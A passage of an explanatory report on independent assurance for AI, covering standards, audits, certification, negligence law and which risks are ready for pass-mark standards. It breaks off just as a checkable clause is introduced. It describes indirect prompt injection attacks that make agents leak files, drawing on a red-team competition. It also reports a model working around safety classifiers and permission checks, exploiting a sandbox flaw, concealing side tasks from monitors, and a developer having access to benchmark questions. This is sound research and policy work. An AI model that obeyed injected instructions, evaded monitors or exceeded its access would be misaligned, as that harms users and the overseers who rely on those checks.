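# Independent assurance bodies and standards for AI safety: setting best practice, gathering evidence and meeting the legal standard of care

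## What assurance bodies and standards do

Independent assurance means that someone other than a product's maker checks the product, or the company behind it, against a stated standard and reports the result to people who cannot check for themselves. Consumer goods, company accounts and food supply chains go through some form of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than any of these, and that publishing more information would not close the gap because many of the important details are confidential and take an expert to interpret.

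Assurance starts with a standard, which is an agreed statement of what to do, what result to reach or how to test. An assessor (an outside auditor, evaluator, test laboratory or certifier) checks a product or company against the standard. A government agency or an accreditation body checks that the assessor is competent and impartial. Buyers then use the result to decide whether to sign a contract, insurers to decide whether to offer a policy and at what price, and regulators to decide whether to intervene. If someone gets hurt, a court may have to decide whether the company was careful enough.

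A hypothetical company runs a consumer chatbot, and some users tell it that they intend to kill themselves. The company wants the chatbot to respond safely every time, and parents, schools, insurers and regulators want to know whether it does. If a user dies after an unsafe reply, the family may sue, and a court will ask whether the company took reasonable care.

### The chain for an electrical appliance

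Underwriters' Laboratories, now UL, is the best-known American test laboratory, and it started with insurers, who paid when buildings burned. In 1893 insurance interests in New England sent a young electrical engineer, William Henry Merrill Jr., to Chicago to study the hazards of electric lighting equipment, according to UL Solutions' *A Century of Trust*. He inspected installations at that year's World's Fair. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* reports that Merrill then opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station, with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional fire underwriters' organisations, and ran his first test on March 24, 1894. The laboratory soon wrote standards as well as testing to them, beginning in 1903 with one for tin-clad fire doors. It has produced more than 1,700 since, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*.

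Four different activities may take place before a manufacturer sells a coffee maker to American offices, and people who write about AI often confuse them. The table follows the definitions in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, and compares the coffee maker with the chatbot.

| Activity | Coffee maker | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Testing (in AI, usually "evaluation") | A laboratory measures how hot the casing gets | An evaluator sends messages that express suicidal intent and scores the replies |
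| Audit | An auditor goes through factory records to see whether the maker meets requirements fixed in advance | An auditor goes through logs and internal documents to see whether the company meets requirements fixed in advance |
| Certification | The laboratory formally states that the model meets the standard and lets the maker apply its mark | A certifier formally states that a named version of the chatbot meets a standard |
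| Accreditation | A higher body finds the laboratory competent and impartial | A higher body finds the evaluator competent and impartial |

A test result is only a measurement. To certify a product, someone must compare the result with a requirement, decide whether the product meets it and take responsibility for that decision. Accreditation concerns only the assessor, so an accredited laboratory can correctly fail every product it tests.

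In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, is at the top of the chain for appliances like this one. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants* describes its role. OSHA recognises private laboratories to test the products, after reviewing their paperwork and generally visiting their premises. The laboratories must be completely independent of manufacturers, vendors and the employers who use the equipment. OSHA audits them regularly, and they must apply for renewal every five years. It does not test the products itself or write the test standards, many of which are published by bodies such as the American National Standards Institute. Recognition covers only particular test standards and sites, as OSHA's *Certificate of Recognition* for UL spells out, and is not an endorsement of any product.

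OSHA regulates employers and has no power over manufacturers. Employers must use approved equipment for 39 types of product, and OSHA inspectors can check for the laboratory's mark and penalise an employer if it is missing. Manufacturers pay for certification because their customers need it. Much of the current argument about AI assurance is about who could create similar demand for certification.

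Assurance can still fail if the standard omits an important risk. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a standard that covers the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element. A laboratory could test flawlessly to that standard, and the buyer would still know nothing about the part most likely to start a fire. Similarly, if a chatbot standard covered only a user's first message, the buyer would have no evidence of how the chatbot behaves later in a long conversation, such as at the fortieth message.

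Test results are also less dependable for AI than for ordinary products, and no standard can fully fix this. Coffee makers from the same production line are much alike, but a company can change its chatbot's model, instructions or filters at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Even if the system doesn't change, a test covers only the situations the tester thought to try. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings tested.

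### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed. In a first-party assessment, the provider checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the product, such as a school district that tries out a chatbot before buying it for students. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. Government is harder to classify. ISO/IEC gives consumer protection regulators as an example of the second party, while NIST treats government as a separate category.

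An assessment by an outside consultant still counts as first-party if the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control. ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence (freedom from another organisation's control) from impartiality (freedom from bias or conflicts of interest). An evaluator that no developer controls may still have a conflict of interest if it hopes to win further contracts.

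### Compliance and adequacy

An assessor can ask whether a company did what it said it would do, or whether what it does is enough. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, call these compliance reviews and adequacy reviews. (They keep the word "audit" for more formal work, typically against legal obligations. The usual terms are compliance audit and adequacy assessment.)

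The chatbot company could easily pass a compliance audit and fail an assessment of adequacy. Its written policy might be to display a crisis line whenever a user states in plain words an intention to die. An auditor samples such conversations, finds the crisis line in every one, and reports full compliance. But the policy does not cover a user who spends an hour describing hopelessness and then asks how many tablets would be dangerous. It also does not stop the chatbot from showing the crisis line and then answering that question. An assessor of adequacy would fail the company on either ground, even though the compliance report is accurate.

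Illinois has put the narrower check into law with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It requires leading AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to undergo annual third-party audits, both starting in 2028. The law's catastrophic risks involve mass casualties or property damage, so it would not cover the chatbot's replies to one suicidal user. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the auditor verifies compliance with the developer's own framework and does not judge whether the safeguards are adequate. A developer could therefore make its audit easier to pass by promising less. The Center found that several developers' frameworks already contain commitments too vague to audit, such as a statement that the company "may" seek outside expert input.

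There is still a decent case for starting with compliance. To judge adequacy, an assessor needs a view of how much safety is enough, and experts still disagree about how to measure AI safety at all. A compliance audit requires only a document containing commitments that can be checked. Audits also have some direct benefits. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management. However, a compliance report doesn't establish whether the safety measures are adequate.

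### Where a standard enters a negligence case

When someone is harmed, the most common legal route is a claim of negligence. In the United States this is mostly state law, built up by judges case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what the person suing must ordinarily prove:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the injured person a certain level of care.
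- **Breach.** The defendant fell below that level.
- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened without the breach, and the connection is direct enough to be fair. Typically a defendant answers only for injuries it could reasonably have anticipated.
- **Damage.** The injury is of a kind the law recognises. Death, physical injury and property damage qualify, while courts are warier of purely financial loss.

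The family in the chatbot case would have to prove all four. Even if they showed that the chatbot gave a terrible reply, they would lose unless they also showed that the company had been careless and that the reply contributed to the death.

"Standard" has two meanings here. The standard of care is the level of care that the law expects, and in a lawsuit a judge or jury decides whether the defendant met it. A technical standard is a document that engineers, clinicians or companies wrote beforehand, and courts use it mainly as evidence that the defendant fell short of the standard of care. American courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). A company usually has to comply with regulations to avoid liability, but complying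 does not guarantee that it will.

Standards can also affect the other elements. A doctor's duty, for example, is tied to the care that prevails in the profession. A published standard that names a hazard also makes it harder for a company to argue that the resulting injury was unforeseeable. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), notes that audit records can help an injured person trace how an AI system led to the harm.

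A clean report does not in itself give a company legal protection. In a note to its definition of a formal statement of conformity, ISO/IEC states that such an assurance provides no contractual or other legal guarantee. One organisation warned in its comments to NTIA that companies might commission audits with the ulterior motive of evading liability, which it called "liability-washing".

### Who does this work in AI

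Formal standards bodies are the oldest of these organisations. They include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write standards through committees in which national bodies take part. AI companies already use some of these standards. Homewood and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, holds a certificate for ISO 27001. That standard covers how an organisation manages information security, so the certificate doesn't show how a chatbot treats a suicidal user.

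Governments have set up institutes to test models. The UK has its AI Security Institute, and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, which was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Brundage and colleagues credit the two with finding safety problems before release that developers then fixed. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the US center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It still helps to build tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions it made with the company Scale AI, on topics that could be used for good or harm. But outsiders can rely on very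 little of what the US government learns. Developers may voluntarily give it access to a model up to 30 days before release, but the testing framework was still confidential in September and neither side has to publish the results, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, Transluce and Redwood Research know the models well but are mostly small. Commercial firms are generally larger and know the models less well. Homewood and colleagues' list of possible reviewers includes the Big Four accountancies, specialist AI auditors such as BABL AI and Holistic AI, and security firms such as NCC Group. They suggest pairing an accountancy with an evaluation firm, so that the accountancy supplies audit practice and the evaluation firm supplies technical knowledge.

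A few institutes work on audit methods but do not conduct audits. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) opened in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI. Its launch paper proposed AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale for how much confidence an audit gives. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reported that AVERI's donors include the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that writes standards and wants auditors to check compliance with them. Insurers also funded William Merrill's electrical testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories.

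AI mostly lacks a body in OSHA's position. Some recent state laws and federal bills would have government designate assessors as "independent verification organisations", but NPR found that evaluators still work without a uniform set of rules. Meanwhile, a political agreement is adding to the demand for them. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates agreed in December. The companies are to hire their external auditors by December 31, 2026. They have until January 31, 2027,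 a month later, to put in place minimum standards for the internal controls those auditors are supposed to check.

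## Deciding whether a risk is ready for a standard

Whoever writes the minimum standards due in January 2027 must decide which risks experts understand well enough to write requirements for. A risk is known if people have seen the harm, or its early stages, and can explain how it happened. It is well-defined if two competent assessors examining the same case would usually agree on whether the harm occurred. Burns from a coffee maker are both known and well-defined. A doctor can recognise a burn, a laboratory can measure how hot the casing gets, insulation keeps the casing cooler, and past injuries show which parts people touch.

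Five questions turn this into a test:

1. Can someone describe the harm so that two assessors agree when it has occurred? If not, the verdict depends on who does the assessment.
2. Do experts understand the path to the harm? If not, the standard may test the wrong step.
3. Can an assessor measure the risk before release? If not, the standard is useful only after someone gets hurt.
4. Does at least one safeguard demonstrably reduce the risk? If not, the standard can only tell a company to hold the product back.
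5. Is there incident experience to learn from? If not, the writers have to guess which failures matter.

A risk can be ready for a standard without a clear yes to all five questions. Agreement and measurement matter most for a standard with a pass mark, because an assessor can't award a pass without them. A lack of incidents matters less, because experiments can partly replace evidence from accidents. The table applies the questions to four risks.

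| Question | Chatbot's replies to suicidal users | Data leakage by AI agents | Help to novices making biological weapons | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can assessors agree? | Mostly, on specific behaviours | Yes | Not on how much help is too much | No |
| Is the path understood? | Partly; danger can build up over several conversations | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Measurable before release? | Yes, with simulated users | Yes, but tests go out of date quickly | Partly; different methods give different answers | Weakly; a model may hide what it does |
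| Proven safeguard? | Yes, on developers' own figures | Yes, limits on what the agent can do | Little public evidence | Little public evidence |
| Incident experience? | Yes, including lawsuits | Yes | Trials rather than attacks | Minor incidents |
| Ready for a pass mark? | Yes, for specific behaviours | Yes | Not yet | No |

### A chatbot's replies to suicidal users

Experts often disagree about what a good chatbot reply looks like. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies on five-point scales. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum, and it was lowest on suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that the disagreement came from different clinical philosophies rather than carelessness. One psychiatrist might put safety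 first, for example, while another might care more about keeping the user engaged.

Clinicians agree much more closely when the questions are about specific behaviours. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and AI-generated users on a 30-item form. The items included whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it gave a valid crisis resource. Agreement was 0.77, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

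Reaching this level of agreement took some work. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that pairs of clinicians using an early draft of the same scoring guide, VERA-MH, gave matching ratings only 36% to 48% of the time. In the later study, all three clinicians gave the same rating about 75% of the time. They had trained together and all worked for one company, Spring Health, so outsiders might agree less. When they disagreed, most commonly one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm".

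Clearer definitions can settle some of these disputes. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a pilot in which every disagreement over one check came from two questions of definition, which a clinician later resolved in writing. Clinicians also seem to agree on how much danger a user is in. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three raters assessed the level of suicide risk in written posts, and their agreement was about 0.94 to 0.96, although they compared only 20 posts. A standard could therefore avoid choosing between clinical philosophies and still require the chatbot to ask about suicidal thoughts, give a working crisis line and never supply methods.

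The path to harm is harder to establish. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that an ordinary-looking request can mean something different after earlier signs of distress, even in a separate conversation. People often dispute how far a reply contributed to a particular death. The writers of a standard don't have to settle those disputes, but they do need to know which replies plausibly add to the danger.

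Developers already measure this risk before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's policy in 91% of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, up from 77% for the previous version. A test of this size can still miss very rare failures. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that it had largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions on claude.ai.

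Automated scoring makes such tests cheap enough to repeat, but it isn't good enough to certify a chatbot by itself. Bentley and colleagues found that AI judges caught only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that clinicians rated as having high potential for harm. The simulated users were also often more or less open about their feelings than the researchers intended, so the test may not properly cover guarded users, whose risk is hardest to detect. The researchers warn against treating VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification.

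There is decent evidence that safeguards help. OpenAI estimated that its 2025 changes made replies that fell short of its suicide and self-harm policy 65% less frequent. Clinicians found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than the older GPT-4o. In May 2026 OpenAI reported a further 50% improvement in safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. These are the company's own figures, and they measure replies rather than injuries.

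There have, sadly, been many incidents to learn from. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and Bentley and colleagues put that at roughly 1.2 million people. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company in December. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

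The complaints are allegations, but they can help people design tests. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* describes a case in which a mother claims that ChatGPT went from being a useful tool to being her son's confidant, and later encouraged his suicide. Testers could simulate conversations that change gradually in this way.

### Data leakage by AI agents

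An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending email or running code. In an indirect prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. The agent may follow them and send a confidential file to a stranger. Assessors will rarely disagree about whether the agent sent the file.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models this way, across 41 scenarios covering many kinds of harmful action. In most scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and an AI judge checked whether its final answer concealed the attack. Attacks succeeded against every model, in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts depending on the model.

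Attackers in the competition knew more about their targets than most real attackers would, so real attacks would probably succeed less often. But even a 0.5% success rate isn't very reassuring, because successes kept coming at a roughly constant rate and a persistent attacker could expect about one in every 200 attempts. Models are improving, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports the company's best result so far on an outside test of this kind.

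Some safeguards don't depend on the model recognising an attack. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) cut leakage to 0% in their tests by letting an agent send data only to approved destinations, and got the same result by separating the component that reads outside text from the component that can act. An auditor could check either measure fairly easily. But the list of destinations has to be closed, which won't suit an agent that must write to new people every day.

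Dziemian and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly demonstrated these attacks on products in use, so standard-setters have plenty of experience to draw on. They also warn that fixed tests go out of date quickly, because new attacks can beat defences that once scored perfectly. A standard should therefore require testing with new attacks at set intervals instead of listing the attacks to try.

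### Help to novices making biological weapons

A standard for AI developers has to define how much help from a model towards a biological attack is too much, and experts have not agreed on an answer. That help would come much earlier than the attack itself, which would be easy to recognise, or the death toll, which a statute can use to define a catastrophe.

The best public evidence on practical laboratory work comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 used the internet alone, and the other 77 used the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five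 tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, which is not a significant difference. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this could have been chance. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped at all.

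This result is only moderately reassuring about mid-2025 models. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

Hong and colleagues' result is even weaker evidence about later models. They caution against using it as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

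The choice of measure also matters. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices computer-based problems instead of laboratory work. With AI, their answers were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat the experts. Many of the models were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so one assessor could have passed them and another failed them, depending on the measure each used. Until experts agree on how well success on computer-based problems predicts success in the laboratory, a pass mark would be largely arbitrary.

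Evidence on safeguards is also limited. The laboratory trial ran with safety classifiers switched off, so it couldn't test them. In the computer-based study, nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards.

### Loss of human control

Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't correct or stop it. Assessors can count smaller acts of disobedience, but they haven't agreed when these amount to a loss of control.

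Assessors might disagree about whether the incidents in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 were ordinary software faults or an early warning. Anthropic's internal monitoring found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The model was apparently trying to finish users' tasks and had no separate goal. In an outside test, it also exploited a flaw in its restricted environment to read files it shouldn't have reached, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity.

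Measurement is the bigger problem. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model is good at concealment, and a count of the incidents that monitors caught leaves out the ones they missed.

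Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour, from "very low" to "low", after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It was right to do so, but another assessor could read the same evidence and choose a different word, so verbal ratings like these are a poor basis for a pass mark.

### Whether to write standards early

Careful developers need a standard to aim for, and courts need one to judge their conduct against. Developers now largely assess their own work. OpenAI's 91% measures compliance with OpenAI's own policy, so nobody can sensibly compare it with another company's score. Courts will have to deal with the current lawsuits whether or not a standard exists. If one is written before there have been many accidents to learn from, they will still have to decide how much weight to give it.

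Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent certification, wants to start with limited areas. Under its plan, described in Axios' *Bill spotlight*, companies could volunteer to be certified to a heightened standard of care in an area such as children's safety and get some legal protection in return. A chatbot standard would then at least not have to wait until experts can measure loss of control. Publishing early also invites useful criticism. VERA-MH's developers released their first version, took public comments for several months and used them to improve the scoring guide.

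The same project shows the danger of setting a standard too soon. In the early version, the AI judge rated 88% of chatbot behaviour as best practice, while clinicians gave that rating to 46%. Clinicians rated 7% as actively damaging, a rating the judge never gave. A certifier that relied on this version would have approved behaviour that clinicians considered damaging, and parents and schools would have trusted the certificate.

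A premature standard can also entrench weak practices, because companies that have paid to meet it have a reason to resist a stricter one. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a checkbox exercise or fall behind changes in the industry. A standard for biological risks that treated the 2025 laboratory trial as proof of safety would have been out of date within about a year.

These objections are strongest against standards that are broad or hard to change. A narrow standard with stated limits and a fixed revision date is probably better than none for the chatbot and for data leakage. Setting a pass mark today for biological weapons or loss of control would mostly give people false confidence.

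### What to standardise in the meantime

An assessor can check how a developer tested a model, what the developer recorded and what it did when something went wrong, even though the developer can't yet prove that it will keep control of the model.

Test reporting is the most developed area. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the first joint guidance from a network of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. The guidance covers how to define the purpose of a test, record the settings and scoring rules so that others can compare results, and keep proper logs. It also covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, because a test with too little elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless.

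The laboratory trial in biology is a good example of careful reporting. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance and disclosed how easily the trial could have missed a real effect. Without that disclosure, a reader could mistake "no significant difference" for proof of safety. A reporting standard could require it whenever a test finds no danger. But some details should stay private. Canada's AI safety institute, in a paper for the same network, recommends openness about methods but would withhold sensitive material such as weapons-related test questions and ways around safeguards.

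Documentation standards could require a developer to record which model it tested and which safeguards were on. Anthropic already records whether each test used Mythos 5.1 or the more restricted Fable 5.1. Brundage and colleagues also want every audit report to state its scope, level of assurance, reasoning and assumptions, and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

A standard for incidents could specify what to log, how to grade severity, whom to tell and how soon, and when to repeat earlier tests. If a parent complained about one of the chatbot's replies, the company would have to preserve the conversation, have a clinician grade it and check whether the current version still makes the mistake. The same rules could cover incidents in which a model breaks out of its test environment, such as the one Anthropic says it disclosed for transparency. Shared records of such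 events would gradually give standard writers the experience with loss-of-control incidents that they now lack.

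## Writing the standard

Once experts agree on a risk, someone has to turn that agreement into words an assessor can apply. For the chatbot, this takes eight steps:

1. **Scope.** State which product, version, languages and users the standard covers. A pass in English is no evidence about Spanish.
2. **Type.** Decide whether to set rules for how the company manages itself, the steps its staff take, how the chatbot behaves or how assessors test it.
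3. **Requirements.** Write each duty as a separate sentence, so that an assessor can fail the company on one and pass it on the rest.
4. **Test method.** Specify who writes the test messages, who grades the replies and what happens when graders disagree.
5. **Pass mark.** State how many failures of each kind the standard allows.
6. **Consultation.** Publish the draft, collect comments and answer them.
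7. **Vote.** Put the final text to the members of the body that will publish it.
8. **Revision date.** Fix a date for reviewing the text, and name events that bring it forward, such as a new kind of product.

In practice, drafters go back and forth between these steps. For example, a requirement probably needs rewriting if nobody can devise a test for it.

### Four types of standard

The choice of type largely determines what a pass is worth.

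| Type | What it sets | What a pass can show | What a pass can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system | Policies, responsibilities, internal audits and reviews | The company has an organised way of running its AI work | That any product is safe |
| Process | Particular steps, such as a risk assessment before each release | Staff took the steps | That the steps worked |
| Performance | A result the product must reach | The tested version reached it in the test | How it behaves in other situations, or after an update |
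| Test-method | How to measure and report something | The measurement is comparable with others | Whether the result is good enough |

For a coffee maker, a limit on the casing's temperature is a performance standard, and instructions on where to attach the thermometer are a test-method standard. The limit isn't much use without the instructions, because two laboratories could measure different spots and disagree on whether the coffee maker passes. The chatbot needs both types of standard for the same reason.

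*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that assessors must examine how a model is made as well as how it performs. Performance standards address the results users care about, but an assessor who tests only the finished model could miss tampering with its training data, which may leave no visible trace. Inspectors of medicines and nuclear plants oversee the design process for similar reasons.

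If safety costs money, a performance limit also gives a company a reason to get as close to the limit as it can without crossing it. And once the test questions are known, a developer can train on them, deliberately or not. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, where OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers. Those who write a performance standard should therefore publish the test method and keep the questions private.

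### Existing standards and drafts

Most AI standards that are available or nearly finished concern management and process. The table gives the status of the main ones, based on a July 2026 list from Luxembourg's government (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026) and later announcements.

| Text | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management-system | Published in 2023 |
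| EN 18286, quality management for the EU AI Act | Management-system | Published in July 2026, in legal effect since October 14 |
| prEN 18228, AI risk management | Process | Draft in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series, testing of AI | Test-method | Under development in July 2026 |
| NIST draft on public documentation | Process | Comments closed on September 16, 2026 |
| NIST draft on AI testing | Framework for choosing test methods | Still an outline on July 30, 2026 |

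None of these sets a result that a model has to reach, although results are what parents and schools most want to know about.

#### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess the risks and effects of its AI systems. The company must also audit itself, have senior managers review the findings, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists controls, and the company may leave some out if it explains why.

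A certified company has shown an outside auditor that this system exists and that staff use it in the part of the business the certificate covers. It has not shown that any of its models is safe, because the standard sets no safety level for models. The chatbot company could list suicide as a risk, decide for itself how much of that risk to accept, review the decision every year and keep its certificate while the chatbot continued to answer questions about tablets. The certificate is still useful to an assessor, because a company that keeps records and knows who is responsible for what is easier to work with.

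The European Commission has also found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission cited basic differences between the two texts in their aims and definitions of risk. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include uncertainty about a company's own goals, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Slides from BSI (2026), Britain's national standards body, also show that ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent to Article 17's requirement for a strategy for complying with the Act.

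#### The European standards

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems and leaves the technical detail to standards. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to write them. The Commission formally requested the standards in 2023 and amended the request in 2025.

EN 18286, which JTC 21 wrote around Article 17, appeared first. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to July 12, 2026. The standard took effect on October 14, when the EU's Official Journal published a decision citing it, and companies that follow it are now legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. It is mainly meant for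 high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, so a general consumer chatbot would probably fall outside its main purpose.

The rest of the standards are late, and in July 2026 JTC 21 was still working on those for risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and data quality. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. The committee also couldn't simply adopt the international management standard, because it didn't fit Article 17.

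CEN and CENELEC responded in October 2025 with what they called an exceptional package of measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts already active in the committee who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A month later, the Commission was still pressing the committee for "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

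EU legislators then postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites the late standards as one reason why complying had become a heavier burden than expected. The law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It moved the deadline for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the deadline for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover from August 2027 to August 2028.

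#### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is trying to shorten the slowest part of writing a standard by preparing a "zero draft", a nearly complete proposal based on public comments, and giving it to a private standards body to finish. The pilot began in March 2025 with two topics. In July 2026, NIST released the draft on documentation for comment, which lists what developers should disclose about models and datasets (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation*, 2026).

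NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) is further behind. It is an outline for a framework that helps organisations choose suitable tests. The framework won't prescribe methods, because NIST thinks the field is changing too quickly, but it will define some terms. Under its definitions, verification checks whether a system matches its specification, while validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. The chatbot company could verify that a crisis line appears exactly as specified, but the chatbot could still fail validation because the specification ignored users who never mention suicide directly.

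NIST plans to send the testing draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in ISO/IEC's work on AI. If the international committee accepts the project, NIST will have no more influence over the result than an ordinary contributor. The outline is not yet a standard, and the text could change a great deal. In August 2026 NIST also published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* and took comments on it until October 6.

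### A clause that an assessor can test

A hurried committee might write this for the chatbot:

> The chatbot should respond appropriately to users in distress and provide suitable resources in a timely manner.

Almost every company would agree to that sentence, and no assessor could fail one for breaking it. A checkable version is longer:

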